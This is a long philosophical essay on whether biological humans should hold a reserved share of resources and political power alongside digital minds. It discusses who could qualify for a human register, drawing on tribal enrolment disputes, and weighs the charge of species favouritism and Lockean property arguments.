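If humans became too small a share of the population to defend a veto in a common legislature, they could have a legislature of their own. *Artificial Persons* asks whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitutional order or relate more like separate peoples, and whether a human could choose to live under the other side's constitution. With two orders, humans could tax and divide their own property without being outvoted, but they could no longer block laws that concerned only digital minds. The two sides would still have to agree about what they shared, such as sunlight and orbits around the Earth, and each would have a veto on those matters,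 as under a double majority.

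## Who counts as a non-copying biological human

A human chamber, a land trust and a yearly dividend all need a register of members. The intended members are non-copying biological humans, meaning people with living bodies and no running digital copies. Everyone alive today fits that description, but it will become harder to apply once people can replace parts of their brains, grow new bodies, or upload themselves by having their brains scanned and run on a computer.

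### Five rules for a register

Leaving aside whether any of them is unfair discrimination, here are five rules that an official could apply:

- Species. The applicant was born a member of *Homo sapiens*. The official checks a birth record or, if there is none, a DNA sample.
- Living body. The applicant has a living human body now, and its brain does at least half of their thinking. A doctor confirms this every few years.
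- Birth date. The applicant was born before a set date, such as 1 January 2040.
- Descent. A founding register lists everyone alive on the first day. Later applicants need at least one biological parent on the register.
- Not copying. The applicant has no running copies, and either cannot make any or has given up the ability for good, under a contract and a technical lock that inspectors have tested.

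The table applies each rule to seven hard cases. Everyone in it was born before the set date unless otherwise noted. "In?" means the answer depends on whether an upload is the same person as the human it came from.

| Case | Species | Living body | Birth date | Descent | Not copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person whose implants do most of their thinking | In | Out | In | In | In, if nobody can copy the implants |
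| Upload that has never copied itself | In? | Out | In? | In? | Out until it gives up the ability |
| Human with a body and 1,000 digital copies | Human in, copies in? | Human in, copies out | Human in, copies in? | Human in, copies in? | All out |
| Upload that has returned to a biological body | In? | In | In? | In? | In, if nobody keeps its old files |
| Child born after the set date | In | In | Out | In | In |
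| Thousands of humans from artificial wombs, made to enlarge the class | In | In | Out | In, if a donor is a member | In |
| Digital mind that has given up copying for good | Out | Out | Out | Out | In |

Bostrom and Shulman hold that a human can survive as an emulation, much as a human can survive a coma. If so, the emulation was born human and qualifies under the rules on species, birth date and descent. But so do the thousand copies in the third row, since each has the same memories and can present the same birth certificate. An official could exclude the extra copies by allowing only one place per birth.

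The living-body rule excludes copies but is unfair to sick people. Someone who needs implants after a series of strokes would stop qualifying once the implants did 51% of their thinking, even though the implants wouldn't make them any more able to copy themselves. A dying person who uploaded to stay alive would also stop qualifying.

A rule that counts only people born before a set date makes the class easy to count and impossible to enlarge, but it excludes children born later, who are as vulnerable to dilution as their parents. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, excluded humans would outnumber members in less than fifty years. If people still died of old age, the class would be empty after little more than a century.

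The human with a thousand copies is harder to judge. The living-body rule lets this person draw a human portion while the copies collect a thousand portions of whatever digital minds divide among themselves, so the person seems to be counted twice. The not-copying rule would exclude this person, but it would also exclude someone who ran one copy for an afternoon, which seems too harsh.

### How each kind of rule can fail

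A rule that excludes only those who copy themselves could admit a great many digital minds. Suppose 8.3 billion humans hold a reserved 10% of everything and 830 billion digital minds divide the rest. Each human then has about 11 times as much as each digital mind. If digital minds can join the protected class by giving up copying, and lose little by doing so, they will gain by joining until members and non-members have the same amount each, which happens after about 76 billion have joined. Humans then hold 0.99% of the total, the same as if everything had been divided equally per head with no reserved share.

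A promise not to copy would not limit the number of applicants, even if every mind kept it. A mind could first make a million copies of itself and have them all promise to stop. Or a factory could keep building minds of slightly different designs, each with copying disabled before it started running.

The not-copying test may also become harder for humans to pass. They pass today because nobody knows how to copy a human brain. Once scanners can do it cheaply, a human who has never copied themselves could start at any time, so they will have to make the same promise as a digital mind.

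A purely biological rule excludes most digital minds but doesn't guard against fast biological growth. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who can have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. At one baby every five minutes, a parent would have about 105,000 children a year. A million such parents, or one person in 8,300, would add 105 billion humans a year, all of whom would qualify under the rules on species, living body and descent.

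Artificial wombs would be much slower. A company would need about 100 million of them to match today's births, and the children would still take two decades to grow up. The danger would be greater if the company could grow adult bodies quickly and load a digital mind into each, because these would also qualify under the living-body rule.

Requiring members to be only "biological" or only "non-copying" therefore leaves a way to flood the class, and requiring both still lets it be flooded with babies produced in reactors. The class also needs a limit on new places. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a society with such reactors would restrict reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota.

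The register could use a quota that gives one place to everyone alive on the starting date. Each member can pass on one and a half places to biological children, so a couple can enrol three. Sperm and egg donors use up their places like other parents, which stops a company from enrolling ten thousand children of one donor. With thirty years to a generation and ordinary lifespans, membership could grow at most about fourfold in a century.

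A couple's fourth child would have no place of their own, so the family should be free to divide its three places among four children.

If each birth gives one place in the human share, a member who runs a thousand copies takes nothing extra from other humans. The ban on copies then serves to keep that share for people who cannot also draw on the digital minds' share. The ban matters most for votes, because someone with a thousand digital selves might defend clean air and farmland less firmly than someone whose only body depends on them.

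### Tribal enrolment in the United States

Native American tribes have long had to decide who may share their land and money. In 1939 the council of Santa Clara Pueblo, in New Mexico, ruled that when a member married an outsider, their children would belong to the tribe only if the father was the member. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, in *Martinez v. Santa Clara Pueblo* (1975), the council was responding to a sudden rise in mixed marriages, which had strained the Pueblo's resources. By the time of the case, about 1,350 members shared some 48,000 acres.

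Julia Martinez, a member, had married a Navajo man. Their daughter Audrey grew up at the Pueblo, spoke its language and took part in its religious ceremonies. But she could not vote, share in any payments to members, or inherit her mother's rights to use land, and after her mother's death she would have no right to stay. If her parents had never married, Audrey would have been a member. Some children of male members belonged to the tribe even though they had grown up far away and knew nothing of its customs.

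It was easy to check which parent belonged to the community, but this was a poor guide to whether the child was part of it. Birth dates and percentages of living brain tissue are appealing for the same reason and could be just as misleading.

The Martinezes sued under a 1968 law that requires tribes to give people the equal protection of tribal laws. They lost at trial, won on appeal, and lost again at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978). The Court held that the law let federal courts hear challenges to detention by a tribe but not a suit like this one. It added that control over membership was central to a tribe's existence as an independent political community. Justice White objected in dissent that Julia Martinez could now appeal only to the council, which had both legislative and judicial powers.

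*Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reports that members of the Pueblo voted overwhelmingly for a change. The council repealed the rule in December 2014, 75 years after adopting it. The Pueblo corrected its own mistake, but too late for people who had already spent their lives excluded from membership.

Other tribes require a minimum fraction of tribal ancestry, known as "blood quantum". A child's fraction is the average of the parents' fractions, so a member's child with an outsider has half the member's fraction. Under a 1/16 rule, if the descendants of one full-ancestry member have children only with outsiders, the first four generations of descendants qualify and the fifth does not.

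The Pala Band in California has a 1/16 ancestry rule for membership. Tulalip News' *Tribal Membership Revocations* puts its casino payments at about $150,000 per member per year. When revenue dropped in 2012, the band cut payments by $500 a month, an old membership dispute resurfaced, and the band expelled a sixth of its members. The dispute was largely about whether one ancestor, Margarita Britten, had been fully or only half Indian. If revenue stays the same, expelling a sixth of the members raises everyone else's payment by a fifth, several times the size of the cut.

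Such disputes predate casinos. In the early 1950s, the Northern Ute of Utah were receiving land-claim payments that rose to roughly $11,000 per member. ICT's *Tribal Per Capitas and Self-Termination* recounts that a "full-blood" faction then sought to remove the "mixed-bloods", and that Congress wrote an ancestry fraction into law in 1954 at the full-bloods' insistence.

Tribal gaming brings in more than $40 billion a year, according to the U.S. Census Bureau (2025), which also suggests that direct payments may have raised living standards on reservations. *The Reluctant Watchdog* (2016), a law review article, accuses tribes of expelling whole families to increase the remaining members' share of the money. Tribes usually reply that they are removing people who never qualified for membership.

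Some statistical evidence suggests that casinos cause expulsions. Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship Shows Tribes with Gaming Operations are 30% More Likely to Disenroll Members* (2021) summarises a paper in which Anna Malinovskaya counted more than 80 tribes that have expelled or banned members or turned away eligible people. Richer or more divided tribes might be more likely both to open casinos and to expel people, so she used geography, such as the distance to a city or highway, to predict which tribes would have casinos. She found that gaming made expulsions much more likely. But her method could not separate the effect of payments to members from the other effects of gaming, and it worked poorly on the full sample of 327 tribes. The United States recognises more than 570 tribes, and most have apparently expelled nobody.

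If a fixed fraction of resources and influence were reserved for 8.3 billion people, expelling one person would not noticeably benefit the others, but expelling a sixth of them would raise everyone else's share by a fifth. Whole categories of people would therefore be at risk, such as those with implants or those born from artificial wombs. Raising the minimum proportion of living brain tissue from 50% to 60% could exclude millions of people at once.

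One precaution would be to put an expelled person's share into a fund for future children, so that current members gain nothing by expelling anyone. Another would be to let an outside court hear appeals against expulsion, and no other cases. The court could then restore people whom humans had already enrolled but could not add anyone new, so even if digital minds appointed its judges, they could not use it to admit digital minds to the class.

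### Leaving and returning

Membership would end when somebody died, deliberately started a copy, or gave up their living body. It should not end because a thief scanned a person's brain and ran the copy. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying among the crimes that someone could commit unseen inside a computer. If victims lost their membership, anyone could shrink the class by copying its members. Members should also be allowed to keep a sealed backup, provided nobody can run it while they are alive.

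If half of all members upload, there are three obvious ways to treat their portions of a 10% share.

| Rule for people who upload | Result if half of humanity uploads |
|---|---|
| They lose their portion to those who stay | Each remaining human has twice as much |
| They take their portion with them | The protected class has 5% instead of 10% |
| They keep one person's income, but the class keeps the assets | The class still owns 10%, and half the income goes to uploads |

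The first rule repeats the Pala problem, because those who stay profit from pushing others out. It also makes a dying person choose between surviving and keeping an income. Under the second rule, the class would own only 1% of everything once nine people in ten had uploaded, even if no digital mind took anything from it.

The third rule seems best. If an upload is the same person as before, it has the same claim to an income, and it would have to divide that income with any copies it made. The class would keep the land and shares, which the upload could not sell or leave to a digital heir. The main drawback is that an upload might run forever, so its income might never return to the class. The same would be true of a human who never aged.

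People who upload could reasonably keep their income but lose their vote in a human chamber. They no longer need food or breathable air, and if most of humanity uploaded and kept its votes, the uploads could decide what happened to everyone else's farmland.

Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2025), the tribe's membership code, allows only adults to give up membership, and nobody can do it for a child. The council questions the member to make sure they understand the consequences, then votes on whether to accept the request. A former member has 30 days to move out of their home on Pueblo land and can never enrol again.

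The questioning and the age limit would suit a human register, since a decision to upload may be hard to reverse. A permanent ban on returning would be unsuitable, because uploading might be the only way to survive an illness that doctors later learn to cure. But if people could return without restriction, someone could upload, make a million copies, put each into a newly grown body and enrol them all.

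Allowing one place per birth solves most of this, since only one of the million could return. If several wanted the place, they could agree among themselves or draw lots. It would be better to let one return while the rest gave up any claim to the place and stayed among the digital minds. The register should not require the returning person to delete the others first, because that might amount to requiring a million deaths. The returned member would have running copies, contrary to the usual rule, but would gain no extra human portion from them.

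A probation period would also discourage people from leaving and returning for profit. The Pueblo uses one for some applicants who have only one member parent. For up to two years, or until adulthood for children, they can receive health care and education but normally cannot vote, hold land or share in any distribution of tribal assets. A returning upload could serve a similar probation while inspectors searched for hidden copies. The inspectors could never be sure of finding them all, since a copy of a mind can be stored on any device with enough space.

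### The claims of the dead

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that past generations might receive part of humanity's allocation, because the dead can arguably still be benefited. The living could carry out their wishes, promote their values, or build more or less accurate replicas of them.

A register that defined membership by species or birth date would include dead people unless it also required members to be alive on a set day, as the Alaska settlement did. Requiring that members not copy themselves would not exclude the dead either, since they cannot do so.

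Giving the dead and the living equal portions would cut the living's share from 10% of everything to 0.8%, because the people alive now are only about 8% of everyone who has ever lived. Under the lower figure, which reserves 1% of humanity's allocation for the dead, each living person would get about 1,100 times as much as each dead person.

A separate fund would suit the dead better than membership. Living trustees would have to run it, and most of the dead left no record of what they wanted. Recorded wishes often conflict, as when two kings wanted the same province. Replicas of the dead would probably be digital minds, which raises another problem. Even one replica for each person who has died would come to about 92 billion, or 11 for every living human. Rival builders might also produce several versions of the same person, with no way to tell which was the most accurate.

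Santa Clara Pueblo's code has a more modest provision for enrolling the dead, and its practical benefit goes to a living applicant. If the old rules shut out several generations of a family, a living descendant can ask the council to enrol their dead ancestors, starting with the earliest, until the descendant has an enrolled parent and can apply.

Much of a fund for the dead might also go to the living, since one of the most common wishes in any century must have been for children and grandchildren to do well. Trustees who followed that wish would pay each recently dead person's portion to that person's family. People who lived many thousands of years ago and still have descendants are probably ancestors of everyone alive, so their portions would go to all living humans.

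## The objection that a human share is species favouritism

A register that admits eight billion humans and turns away every digital mind invites the complaint that it favours one species. Step by step, the complaint runs:

1. Some digital minds have the same moral status as humans, meaning that they matter just as much for their own sake.
2. Beings with equal status have equal claims to resources and influence, unless a relevant difference between them justifies something else.
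3. Species, the material a mind runs on, and the way it came into existence are not relevant differences.
4. Therefore a share reserved for humans is unjust.

Step 1 is hypothetical for now, but such minds would probably exist at some point during a share meant to last for millennia. Step 4 follows only if humans and digital minds do not differ in any other relevant way. Defenders of a human share have therefore either disputed step 3 or looked for another difference.

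### Equal status and equal treatment

Step 3 draws on two principles that Shulman and Bostrom take from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under these principles, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon (substrate non-discrimination) or one was born and the other built (ontogeny non-discrimination).

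These principles cover less than their names suggest. They apply directly to an accurate emulation of a human brain, but most AIs would not closely match any human. Mathers adds that someone could accept the first principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests, because they believe only biological neurons can produce consciousness. If they were right, no digital mind would have the same experience as a human, so the principle would never apply.

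Bostrom and Shulman mention two possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that babies and pets gain status from their relationships with beings of higher status. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives a severely cognitively disabled human a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the human could so easily have had typical human abilities. But both exceptions raise the status of beings with lesser abilities, and neither lowers the status of a digital mind that can do everything a human adult can.

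Defenders of a human share have a stronger argument in the fact that beings with equal moral status may be treated differently. A doctor may give a scarce treatment to a younger patient who will benefit more, without thinking that the older one matters less. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) makes the same point about engineered mice, which may need different care from ordinary mice but have the same status because both kinds deserve compassion.

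Differences in need can therefore justify unequal payments. If a human needs $10,000 a year and a digital mind needs $390 of electricity, a state that cared equally about both might pay the human about 26 times as much. This reasoning can justify a guaranteed minimum for humans, but not 10% of all resources, because a human who owns billions of stars is not in need.

Once everyone has enough, giving equal weight to everyone's interests may favour digital minds, because a super-beneficiary gains more from each further dollar than a human does. Some digital minds might also be what Shulman and Bostrom call super-patients, beings whose moral status is higher than a human's. Whatever a human share provides beyond human needs therefore requires a justification other than equal weight for interests.

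### Williams's defence of a human standpoint

The philosopher Peter Singer calls favouring humans as such "speciesism". According to *Science and Speciesism*, he borrowed the word from Richard Ryder and used it in the 1975 book *Animal Liberation* for a bias towards the interests of one's own species. Singer's view allows interests to differ between species. Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas* gives the example of a chicken, which has an interest in avoiding pain but presumably none in hearing the Beatles. A human can therefore have claims that a chicken lacks, although equal pains count equally. Digital minds might enjoy the Beatles as much as humans do, which would leave far fewer differences of interest to justify favouring humans.

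In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2006) argues that favouring humans need not be a prejudice. He denies that the universe has a point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. Humans are more important to us, and we can act on that without believing that humans are more important absolutely.

Singer would ask for a reason to favour humans, since "because he's white" is not a good reason for hiring somebody. Williams replies that racists seldom rely on the bare fact of race. When challenged, they make false claims about intelligence or character. He thinks "it's a human being" needs no such support. Rescuers who hear that people are trapped in a burning building do not ask whether the victims are rational before they mobilise. Singer wants to judge each individual by properties such as self-awareness instead of by species. Williams asks why those properties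 should matter morally if being human does not.

Williams also attacks the ideal that Singer and other utilitarians appeal to, an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He argues that anyone who felt all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. Williams concludes that people can stay sane only if their sympathy is limited, and that we should extend our concern to animals as part of a humane life.

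*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, counters that Singer's side does not need a cosmic viewpoint either, since a person can judge from within human life that humans are not more important. Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who supports human enhancement, objects that species membership is arbitrary and that Williams underestimates how closely favouring humans resembles racism. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, and Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, defend Williams against Savulescu.

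Even if Williams is right about animals, the defence is weaker when those outside the favoured group can argue. Part of his case against the comparison with racism is that animals cannot ask for a justification or understand one, so the only question is how we should treat them. Digital minds could ask for one, and Williams says of intelligent aliens that anyone who thought it was just a question of how to treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

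In one of Williams's stories, kind, capable aliens offer to run human affairs, which would mean painlessly removing some of our culture. Some humans want to collaborate because the aliens have good arguments, while others resist in the name of humanity. Williams ends by asking, "Which side are you on?" He thinks the resisters appeal to a real ethical idea, loyalty to one's species, which we already use when we give people special consideration for being human.

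But digital minds could ask one another the same thing. A constitution that governs both populations needs reasons that both can accept, and humans' loyalty to one another gives digital minds no reason to grant the share that it leads humans to press for. Williams allows that the principles humans share with the aliens might not tell them how to live together, and that the best available arrangement might be to sign a non-aggression pact and live apart. His argument is a better case for partition than for a permanent human claim on a common economy.

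Emulations make it unclear who the loyalty covers. Williams uses "human being" to mean an animal of our species, which excludes an emulated grandmother, though her grandchildren would probably still be on her side.

### Special ties and digital colleagues

According to many moral theories, people owe more to those close to them than to strangers. Pogge (2007) recommends this idea as a response to Singer and points to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's work on it. A parent can put their own child first without thinking that other children matter less. States do something similar when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Perhaps humans as a group may also put other humans first.

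Shulman and Bostrom object that digital minds may be part of our communities, working as administrators, advisers, factory workers and personal assistants. A Norwegian who has worked beside a digital adviser for ten years has a closer tie to it than to a Bolivian farmer they will never meet. If closeness decides who gets special consideration, the adviser has a stronger claim to it than the farmer.

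A defender of a human share could answer that ties need not be personal, since most citizens of a country never meet and are connected by shared institutions. But digital minds who work in a country and pay its taxes also share its institutions, while a Bolivian farmer doesn't share Norway's. The only tie that connects all humans and excludes every AI is common descent, which amounts to species membership.

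Spending one's own money also differs from dividing what belongs to nobody. A mother may spend her wages on her son, but if she were a judge dividing an estate between him and a stranger, she could not favour him. Allocating unclaimed stars among humans and digital minds is closer to the judge's task. Special ties might justify how humans use what they already own, but their ownership would first have to be justified on grounds that do not depend on species.

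### Agar's reasons not to create stronger claimants

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who writes on human enhancement, wants humans to act earlier. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar, 2012) starts from three levels of moral status: rocks have none, sheep have some, and persons have more. Since minds could improve far beyond ours, Agar thinks there is probably a fourth level, even if our limited minds cannot describe it. He calls beings at that level post-persons.

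Humans perform painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to study human diseases. A monkey with Parkinson's disease would receive an expensive new therapy only after every human patient had received it. Agar infers that post-persons might be entitled to use humans in the same way and to put human needs last. He assumes that they would treat humans exactly as humans deserved, so humans could complain only about the earlier decision to create "especially morally needy beings". Since there is no duty to create such beings, Agar concludes that we should not.

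Agar is concerned with beings of higher moral status, but part of the reasoning also applies to large numbers of beings. A trillion digital minds with ordinary human status would also have needs that nobody was obliged to create. A total utilitarian would disagree, because on that view the happiness of new beings is a reason to create them.

Critics have attacked several steps of this argument. The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks personhood is a threshold, so a cleverer person has the same moral status as any other. Douglas (2013) finds this response inadequate and offers a different one in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*. According to Catholic Exchange's *Dangerous*, Ingmar Persson expects that ordinary humans might benefit from living among morally wiser beings who could help them avoid catastrophe. And anyone who thinks the monkey experiments are wrong can use the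 same analogy to argue that a higher status would not entitle post-persons to sacrifice us.

The main difficulty with using Agar's argument to defend a human share is that it gives humans a reason to restrict which minds they build, but no reason to keep resources from minds that already exist. If post-persons did exist, his argument would count against the share, because their needs would take precedence over ours. At most, a defender can use Agar to argue that nobody should build a new population unless it can live well on what humans do not need.

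### Would we accept the rule among humans?

Digital minds can multiply faster than humans, and this matters for dividing resources whatever the minds are made of. In Shulman and Bostrom's symmetry test, we consider whether we would accept the same rule for humans who could make babies from garden debris or duplicate themselves. The test applies to resources as well as votes.

Suppose a town of 1,000 people divides the income from a forest equally. One resident buys a reactor that turns garden debris into a baby every five minutes, and after a month has about 9,000 children. Under the old rule, the family would take 90% of the income and everyone else would lose nine tenths of theirs. Most people would let the town change the rule. It could require a deposit or a permit for each child, or give the whole family one portion to divide. None of these rules implies that the children matter less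 than anyone else.

Duplicates are a similar case. If a resident walked into a machine and 500 identical adults walked out, few people would think the 500 should receive a third of the forest's income. The 500 might instead share the original resident's portion and single vote.

The test therefore supports rules that stop people from gaining by copying. Such a rule for a common fund would give one portion to each human and each original digital mind, and copies would divide their original's portion, so copying would never reduce anyone else's income. The rule applies regardless of species, so a human who made a thousand copies would also have to share one portion with them.

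Limits on population growth should not be enforced by penalising the new arrivals, however, because they have done nothing wrong. China's 2010 census found about 13 million people without household registration, many of them born in breach of the one-child policy, and they had trouble attending school and getting medical care. Around the end of 2015, the government ordered officials to register them all. Unlike a fine on the parents, keeping children out of school punishes them for somebody else's decision. By the same reasoning, a society could fine a company heavily for making illegal copies, but it should not leave the copies without the means to live.

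The test does not support giving each human more than a digital mind that has never copied itself. An upload might have no copies and have permanently given up the ability to make any. With a 10% human share and 100 digital minds for every human, a human would still have 11 times as much as this upload. The upload is like someone in the town who owned a baby reactor but dismantled it without ever using it. Nobody would cut that person's forest income to an eleventh because other owners had used their reactors to produce many children.

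A defender might say that officials cannot tell which digital minds will copy themselves, so they must treat them all alike. Insurers charge young drivers more for a similar reason. But insurers lower the price for drivers who go years without an accident, and the defender's argument weakens as officials get better at inspecting digital minds. Where officials can confirm that a mind cannot copy itself, concern about rapid copying gives them no reason to pay it less than a human.

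A factory that mass-produces slightly different minds, with copying disabled, is a harder case, because each mind could truthfully say that it had gained nothing by copying. Under the symmetry test, the factory is responsible, because it is in the same position as the parent with the reactor. The same rule, that makers must cover their creations' needs, would require a deposit of $7,800 for a digital mind and $200,000 for a human child. If savings earn 5% a year, those deposits would provide $390 and $10,000 a year respectively.

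The deposit would keep a basic income from running out, but it would not justify giving a human 400,000 stars while a digital mind receives $390 a year. Anyone who wants humans to have that much more than they need has to show that humans have some other claim to it.

### The comparison with racial privilege

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They urge anyone inclined to give humans a special privilege to look first at the discredited views that people once used to justify oppressing human groups and abusing animals. The likeness is uncomfortable because in both cases the people who write the rule receive more under it because of what they were born as.

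Racial doctrines rested on false claims about ability, whereas digital minds really could multiply far faster than humans. But a real difference justifies only rules that respond to it, and neutral wording does not make a rule fair. Oklahoma once required voters to pass a literacy test but exempted anyone whose ancestors could vote on 1 January 1866. The rule did not mention race, but very few Black citizens qualified for the exemption, and the US Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1915. A register limited to people born before the first digital mind would be unfair in the same way, because it would exclude every digital mind without mentioning species, including those that could not copy themselves.

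Shulman and Bostrom add that digital minds would vary widely, so we would not owe them all the same things. That is a fair reason to treat a mind with alien needs differently from a human, but it does not apply to emulations, whose minds would be like ours.

A stronger difference is how little each excluded individual would lose. In the table, humans receive exactly the share shown and divide it equally, and digital minds divide the rest equally.

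| Digital minds per human | 10% share: each human has | 10% share: each digital mind, compared with equal division | 0.01% share: each human has | 0.01% share: each digital mind, compared with equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 times a digital mind's part | Loses 9% | A hundredth of a digital mind's part | Gains 1% |
| 10,000 | 1,100 times | Loses 10% | The same | No change |
| 1 million | 110,000 times | Loses 10% | 100 times | Loses 0.01% |

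If a fixed fraction of resources is reserved for humans, each human's advantage over each digital mind grows without limit as digital minds multiply. But each digital mind never loses more than that fraction of an equal share, because the loss is spread across so many of them. South Africa's land laws, by contrast, had by the late 1930s confined Black Africans, about 70% of the population, to some 13% of the land, roughly four fifths less than an equal division would have given them.

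A small loss can still be a serious wrong. When American cities made Black passengers sit at the back of the bus, the material loss was a few metres of walking, but the rule was meant to insult them. Bostrom and Shulman think the most important function of their non-discrimination principles is to stop digital minds from becoming "an abused subordinate caste". A human share is much less like racial supremacy if digital minds have full legal protection and humans have no general power over them. A human veto over every law would give humans that power, but a veto only over changes to the share might not.

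Williams observes that many people distrust group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that a weak group needs solidarity to defend itself, while a strong group can use it to keep others down. Humans would be dominant when they wrote the rule protecting their share, but within a lifetime they might depend on it for protection, once a digital majority held most of the power. Even then, if humans were still 1,100 times as rich as the average digital mind, it would be hard to see them as a vulnerable minority.

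### Minorities that are expensive to protect

Shulman and Bostrom compare a human share with the protection societies give to minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Most people think such protection is permissible, even when the money could do more good elsewhere. But the examples support rather different conclusions.

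Elderly and disabled people receive help because they need it. Rich countries spend about 8% of their output on public pensions, so a 10% human share would not have an unusual total cost. But people over 65 make up nearly a fifth of the population in those countries, while humans might make up only a hundredth or a millionth of a population that includes digital minds.

People give white rhinos land and armed guards largely because they want the species to exist. Digital minds might feel the same way about the species that built them. That would support giving humans reserves and a comfortable life, but not a claim on economic growth, and the protection would last only as long as digital minds continued to care about humans.

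The Royal Family is the closest match, since it keeps a historical privilege that nobody would design today. Its official funding is even set as a percentage of the profits of the Crown Estate, a large portfolio of land and property. When offshore wind farms greatly increased those profits, the government cut the percentage from 25% to 12%, starting in 2024. The British were willing to keep paying for a monarchy but did not want its income to rise with every windfall. A digital majority might likewise cut the human share, and that would be hard to call unjust if humans still lived very well.

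### The versions that best survive

A guaranteed minimum based on need withstands the objection best. It gives humans food, clean air, living space and energy, and it gives digital minds whatever they need to live. Humans receive more because their bodies take more resources to sustain. No premise of the objection counts against this, since on almost any view a difference in need is a relevant reason to give different amounts.

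A rule against gaining resources or influence by copying minds also withstands this objection, provided it applies to humans who copy themselves and leaves no copy destitute. It keeps copies from diluting people's shares, but new digital minds that are not copies could still reduce the human share unless their makers had to provide for them.

A small reserved fraction, such as 0.01%, is easier to defend as a compromise between people who disagree about what digital minds are owed than as a matter of justice. It would eventually give humans more than they need, for no reason except their species, but at worst each digital mind would have a ten-thousandth less than it otherwise would. Digital minds can also ask for something in return, such as legal rights and a ban on creating miserable minds.

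A 10% share that excludes every digital mind forever is the hardest to defend on these grounds. Its supporters could make it fairer by admitting, at a limited rate, digital minds that have permanently given up copying. A lottery for ten million places a year would add a billion digital members to the register in a century. If the human population stayed at 8.3 billion, each human's portion would fall by about 11%. Minds that lost the lottery would still have a complaint about the shortage of places, but no rule would permanently exclude their kind.

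## Property claims that do not depend on species

A homeowner does not lose part of the house when a stranger moves to town, even though the stranger matters just as much. Humans might similarly argue that they can keep what they hold as a digital population grows, because they arrived first and acquired it fairly. This argument doesn't favour a species, because a digital mind that already owned something could say the same to humans born later. How much the argument protects depends on why arriving first, or having built something, should give anyone a right to keep what they have.

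### Taking what nobody owns

Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) begins with a world that belongs to everyone in common. Locke argues that people own their bodies and their labour, so someone who gathers acorns or ploughs a field mixes their labour with it and comes to own it without anyone else's consent. This holds, he writes, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others", a condition that philosophers call the Lockean proviso. For example, someone who drinks from a river injures nobody, because plenty of water is left for others.

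Modest human claims in space would easily satisfy Locke's proviso. If each living person took one star, humans would claim only one in every 48 billion reachable stars. A claim to 10% of the stars would satisfy the proviso only until there were about 75 billion digital minds, because beyond that each digital mind would get fewer stars than each human. Humans would also have to do some work on the stars, since Locke holds that people acquire land by using it, not by declaring it theirs.

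Locke also limits what people may take to what they can use before it spoils. If grass rots inside someone's fence, the land still counts as waste and another person may take it. Starlight that nobody collects is lost, so under this rule humans who held billions of stars and left them idle would have a weak claim to them. Locke allows larger holdings once people have agreed to use money, which does not spoil, but this helps someone who owns shares more than someone who owns an unused galaxy.

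Locke also gives less weight to being first than to being productive. He suggests that a thousand acres of uncultivated America yield no more than ten good acres in Devon, and that someone who encloses and improves land in effect gives land to everyone else. Colonists used arguments of this kind to justify taking territory from Native Americans, who had been there first. The same reasoning could count against humans, since solar panels on one family's house plot could power about ninety digital minds.

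Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives owners more protection by weakening the proviso. When someone takes a piece of land, others lose the chance to take it and the freedom to walk or graze animals on it. Nozick counts only the lost use, and lets the owner make up for it. Latecomers have no complaint if they are at least as well off as they would have been had the land stayed open to all, and Nozick thinks a market economy is productive enough to ensure this nearly always. But the condition still applies after the land has an owner, so if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever they like.

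On this version, humans could keep almost everything they own. A digital mind would probably not exist without chip factories and power stations, so it could hardly show that private property had made it worse off. But digital minds could use the same rule against humans. If they reached the stars first, they could take all of them, provided that this left humans no worse off than if the stars had stayed unowned. They could then leave humans with roughly what they have today.

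The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Nozick's proviso was far too easy to satisfy, even among humans. In his example, two people live off unowned land until one takes all of it and hires the other, who ends up slightly better off than before. The proviso allows this even if the second person could have managed the land just as well and become the rich one. Whoever claims the land first gets nearly all the gains. Anyone who relies on the proviso to protect a human share is therefore counting on humans to stay ahead of digital minds in acquiring new resources.

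### Having funded and built the digital economy

Investors who paid for data centres and engineers who designed the software have claims based on more than having arrived first. Shareholders own the resulting firms by agreement with everyone who sold them labour and materials, so they have a claim to future profits as well as to what they put in. Locke accepts claims of this kind, holding that turf cut by a servant belongs to the employer.

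Locke's servant, however, agreed to work for wages. A digital mind also has a claim to its own labour, if Locke is right that this claim comes with being a person, and it has not sold that labour until it makes a contract it was free to refuse. Its builders might say they own what it does because they made it, but making somebody, however skilfully, doesn't cancel that person's claim to their own work. Parents who planned every detail of a pregnancy still would not own their daughter's salary. Locke also denies, in the *First Treatise*, that a father owns his child, but his reason is that only God knows how to construct a living being. That reason may not apply to digital minds, because a company might understand quite well how to construct one.

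A builder could reasonably ask to recover the cost of creating a digital mind. If a mind cost $30,000 to create and repaid $3,000 a year, it would clear the debt in about 14 years at 5% interest. The builder would then have no further claim, like any other creditor who has been fully repaid. This claim is brief compared with a human share meant to last for millennia.

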